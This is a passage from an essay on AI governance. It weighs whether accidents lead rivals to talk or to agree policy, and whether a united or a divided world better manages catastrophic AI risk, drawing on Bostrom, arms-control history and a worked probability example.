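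The crisis was only one of several causes of the treaty, though. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and the public had been angry about radioactive fallout for even longer. The talks had stalled largely over inspections. The treaty avoided that dispute by still allowing underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Each side could monitor the other kinds of test with its own instruments.

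Governments have no equivalent for AI yet. Rival states have not spent years bringing an agreement close to completion, and few limits on AI are as easy to check from outside. If negotiators prepared a draft and worked out how to verify compliance before the next accident, governments alarmed by that accident would at least have an agreement ready to sign.

France and China refused to join the treaty. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

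### Whether shocks produce talk more readily than policy

Shocks are likely to lead to shared communication more easily than to shared policy. A government can promise to pass on warnings without slowing its own AI programme, passing a law, or agreeing with its rival about what went wrong. Both sides also gain from avoiding a war over a misunderstanding, even if they compete fiercely. A limit on AI has immediate disadvantages, which may be much greater for one side than the other.

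A shock can even strengthen the case for competing. After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. People who already fear a rival's AI can treat any accident as further proof that the rival must not get ahead.

The record supports the claim only weakly. Chernobyl fits it well, but the missile crisis fits it badly, and the 2026 dialogue was on its way before anything had gone wrong. Chernobyl and Cuba are among the best-known cases partly because agreements followed them, so relying on them probably overstates how much shocks achieve. Rivals also sometimes agree to talk in quiet periods, as the United States and China did in 2024. A fairer test would list every agreement of both kinds between major rivals since 1945 and compare the number that followed within a year of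 a serious accident or crisis with the number expected by chance.

Several developments would count against the claim that talk comes more easily:

- The United States and China could agree on a binding limit, such as compulsory testing before release, while the incident channel was still unused or undefined.
- Countries that regulated AI differently before July 2026 could pass similar laws without negotiating, as they do in the Centre for Future Generations' "Decentralised Mayhem". It would be shared policy without any shared forum.
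- A serious accident could occur at a Chinese or American developer, and its government could fail to use the channel. In that case the July breach would have produced an announcement about communication but not much communication.

The last of these is a real possibility even with a binding convention. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. Other countries knew about the release only because their own instruments had detected it.

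## Whether a divided world is more dangerous than a united one

If AI accidents lead mostly to talk rather than action, the world may stay divided over AI for a long time. How bad that would be depends partly on whether a person is more afraid of a careless developer, who is harder to stop in a divided world, or a bad government, which is harder to remove in a united one. The world could be united under one dominant power or under agreed governance, or it could be divided into two blocs or a patchwork. Societies could also split internally under any of these four arrangements.

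### The case for unity

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball through luck, not caution. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass, somebody would probably have destroyed many cities by now.

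Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests clash, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

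Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, and unity would help with some much more than others:

- Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups. Each state would have to watch its own people very closely, and a world authority would mainly make sure that every state did so.
- Powerful states gain a strong incentive to do something devastating, such as striking first with nuclear weapons. Unity helps most here, because an authority could forbid the act and enforce the ban.
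- Millions of people each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. An authority could make every country do its part.
- A technology has a hidden danger that nobody recognises in time. Unity helps least here, because people would choose to use the technology even if they coordinated perfectly.

A common authority could prevent some disasters with advanced AI more easily than others. If developers know that a system is dangerous and build it only because a rival will, the authority could stop them. If they mistakenly believe it is safe, the authority's own experts might make the same mistake, although they would have more time to test the system.

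Preventing mass destruction, if it became easy, could require very unpleasant measures. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not recommend it. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also deliberately says little about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance, so his paper gives one reason for unity without weighing it against the reasons for division.

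Bostrom doubts that the world could wait to unite until it saw a "black ball" coming, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country racing towards superintelligence risks being overtaken by its rival, starting a war, and losing control of AI. Racing leaves less time to learn how to control AI and draws people and money away from that work. It also makes rivals less willing to do safety research together, and secrecy keeps outsiders from questioning what developers are doing.

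Having many AI developers increases the risk that one of them will go ahead with an unsafe project. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even if all 72 took safety seriously, they would disagree about what was safe, and the one that most underestimated the danger would be likely to go ahead first. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse.

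They worry that an AI race would encourage governments to let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating a launch decision, is a precedent. They are less sure that a government would start a preventive war against a nuclear-armed rival.

All this is a stronger argument against racing than for a united world. Rendall and colleagues say it isn't clear that China is racing, and Washington's loosening of some chip controls suggests that the United States hasn't raced consistently either. They want both countries to avoid starting a race, and think joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail. They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. A divided world whose members didn't race would avoid many of the dangers they describe, though not the unilateralist's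 curse.

### The case for division

A tyrant who ruled the whole world would face no foreign armies like those that removed Hitler. Bostrom accepts that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow an experiment that could show people a better way to live. The essay *Singleton* counts a stable world tyranny, backed by mass surveillance, as an existential risk in itself (a threat of extinction or permanent ruin).

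In a divided world, people can also leave the worst countries. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that people harmed by a world government's policies couldn't "vote with their feet". More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and their departure showed everyone else which German system was failing. But a bloc can stop people from leaving when too many do, as East Germany's government did by building the Berlin Wall. Leaving also wouldn't protect people from an AI accident that affects every country.

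Thalidomide shows how much it can help when countries make different decisions. A West German company began selling the sedative in 1957, and dozens of countries allowed it. The American regulator held up approval because it wasn't satisfied with the safety data. By the time doctors connected the drug with severe birth defects in late 1961, it had harmed roughly 10,000 children, very few of them in the United States. A single world regulator might have been as careful as the American one, but if it had approved the drug, no country would have escaped. Separate decisions limited the harm because it stayed in the places where people took the drug, whereas harm from a dangerous AI system might spread beyond the country that approved it.

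Surveillance might even create some of the people it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that a significant fraction of the people who would like to see civilisation destroyed are radicalised by totalitarianism. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

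A novel is weak evidence for this, and the effect may be small. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, since one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, doubling their number might not raise the risk much. Ćirković also suggests mapping how technologies depend on one another so that researchers can identify the dangerous ones in advance, which would be useful in a united or a divided world.

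### A worked example

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe during the transition to advanced AI. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

Now suppose one authority replaces all ten, with the same 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − (0.98 × 0.9), or about 12 per cent, so unity looks safer. If the chance of tyranny is 20 per cent, the total is about 22 per cent and division looks safer. The two arrangements are equally dangerous when the chance of tyranny is about 17 per cent.

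With *n* developers, each with a risk of *p*, this break-even point is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. With two developers it falls to 2 per cent, so two blocs that don't fight are the better choice if a single authority's risk of tyranny is above 2 per cent. If the blocs also have a 10 per cent chance of a devastating war, their total risk rises from 4 to about 14 per cent, slightly worse than that of an authority with a 10 per cent chance of tyranny.

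Other assumptions matter just as much:

| Assumption | Ten developers | One authority, 10 per cent chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 2 per cent | 18% | 12% |
| Racing raises each developer's risk to 3 per cent | 26% | 12% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 10% | 12% |
| Common rules halve the risk at eight of the ten | 11% | 12% |
| Only a quarter of the accidents spread worldwide | 5% | 10% |

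Shared flaws make division less dangerous. If all ten developers rely on the same faulty safety test, their failures tend to happen together, so fewer separate things can go wrong. In the extreme case, where they all fail or none does, ten developers are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. But a shared flaw also removes much of the benefit of having different approaches to compare.

Partial rules reduce the total risk from 18 to 11 per cent without giving anyone control of all AI development. But this assumes that the risk from the two developers outside the rules stays the same. If they attract the riskiest projects and their risk rises to 5 per cent each, the total is 17 per cent.

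The last row of the table is especially important because the case for unity depends heavily on accidents being global. If a typical AI disaster destroyed a company or damaged one country's power grid, other countries could help with the recovery and learn from what went wrong.

The example also treats tyranny and catastrophe as equally bad. Someone who thinks people might eventually overthrow even a very stable tyranny should give tyranny less weight. The risk of abuse also accumulates over time, so an authority with a 0.2 per cent chance of abuse each year would reach the 17 per cent break-even point after about 90 years. If AI is dangerous mainly for a decade or two, a temporary authority could be much safer than a permanent one, provided somebody could make it give up its power.

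Nobody has a good estimate of the real chance of abuse. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2008), gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. That estimate already allows for the possibility that no world government forms. If only a world government could produce such a tyranny, Caplan's figure would imply a 20 per cent chance of tyranny under a world government if the chance of one forming were 25 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance if it were 50 per cent. The same guess can therefore support either side of the worked example.

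The legal scholar Ilya Somin guessed on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that even with a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two was "far less than 50%", but he still thought the risk serious enough to justify caution. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* ranks this risk somewhat below the most pressing problems, because a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and both are difficult. AI could make both easier, so estimates based on past dictatorships may be too low.

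### Four world orders compared

This table rates how serious each danger would probably be. "E" marks judgements based mainly on evidence from history or from 2026, and "A" marks those based mainly on argument.

| Danger | Two blocs | One dominant power | Agreed governance | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global accident or misuse | High: rivals cut corners to stay ahead (A) | Medium: the leader has less reason to hurry, but nobody can inspect it (A) | Low, if the rules reach every developer (A) | High: careless developers can move to wherever rules are weakest (A) |
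| Great-power war | High: the Cold War rivals came close to nuclear war (E) | Medium: rivals may attack before the leader is secure (A) | Low: inspections reduce the fear of a surprise (A) | Medium: Europe's many powers fought often before 1945, but most pairs of states have no serious quarrel (E) |
| Lasting tyranny | Medium: a leader can oppress its own bloc, but the other bloc survives (E) | High: no outside power could remove a dictator (A) | Medium: members can restrain the authority, unless it controls the best AI (A) | Low: tyrannies are common, but none has ever covered the world (E) |
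| Uncorrected mistakes | Medium: people can compare two systems, as they did in divided Germany (E) | High: the leader can hide its failures and prevent alternatives (A) | Medium: treaties are slow to change, though members have tightened the ozone treaty several times (E) | Low: some countries avoid a mistake and others can copy them, as with thalidomide (E) |
| Unequal benefits | Medium: each leader courts poorer countries but expects loyalty in return (E) | High: Washington's order of June 2026 cut off even its allies (E) | Medium: poorer countries can bargain before they sign, but may get only promises (A) | High: countries without chips or money fall behind (E) |

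No AI accident has yet been a global catastrophe, so every judgement about global accidents rests on argument. The case for unity relies most on the danger of such accidents. The case for division has better evidence, but that evidence comes from medicines, migration and old wars, and AI may behave differently.

Agreed governance has the best ratings partly because it has never been tried. The table compares a treaty that works with blocs and patchworks that have their usual faults. A treaty that several countries secretly broke might be more dangerous than open rivalry, since the countries that kept it would be unprepared.

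The ratings for war are also debatable. The Cold War ended without direct fighting between the superpowers, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that two countries with controllable superintelligence might settle into a stable balance. They expect the danger of war to be greatest before that balance forms. Unity doesn't guarantee peace. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war within the Chinese empire from 1850 to 1864, killed perhaps 20 million people.

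Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect controllable superintelligence to produce enough for everyone to have a high income, if whoever controls it chooses to share. Under a dominant power, inequality and tyranny are therefore closely related problems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend checks within companies and governments as well as between countries, because a chief executive or a president could misuse AI long before anyone formed a world government.

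### Common rules for a few dangers

The world could unite on some issues and remain divided on others. Bostrom's argument supports strong global powers only where a failure to cooperate would devastate civilisation. For AI, common rules might cover systems that help people make biological weapons, control nuclear weapons, or improve themselves without human supervision. Each country could still decide for itself about schools, courts, privacy and copyright.

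A mixed order like this would keep most of the advantages of a patchwork. People could still leave a country whose AI policies they hated, and governments could learn from one another. It would also need a much less powerful authority than one that ran all AI development, so a tyrant who captured it would gain less power.

One objection is that narrow powers tend to grow. Inspectors who enter data centres to look for work on biological weapons could also find tax evasion or political dissent, and some governments would ask them to. The European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951 to manage two industries, grew into a union with a parliament, a court and, for most members, a shared currency. But its members agreed to each major expansion by treaty, and Britain was able to leave. Such growth is much less worrying when governments must consent to it and can withdraw.

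The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, suggests a way to limit the growth of a treaty body's powers. Its members can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already lists, and the decision binds all of them. To add a new chemical, they have to amend the treaty, and the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Under a similar AI treaty, the governing body could lower a limit on computing power by vote but would need fresh ratification to regulate a new kind of activity.

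The opposite objection is that narrow rules fail. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors, so an AI treaty with inspectors could do better, but inspections that work today might not be enough later. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Governments could then enforce a rule only by monitoring ordinary computers as well.

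The two objections are connected, because a rule may have to expand to avoid failing. A mixed order is most likely to last if dangerous AI remains expensive to build, or if defences improve enough that a few hidden projects can't cause a global catastrophe. If neither happens, governments may eventually have to choose between a serious risk of catastrophe and the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes.
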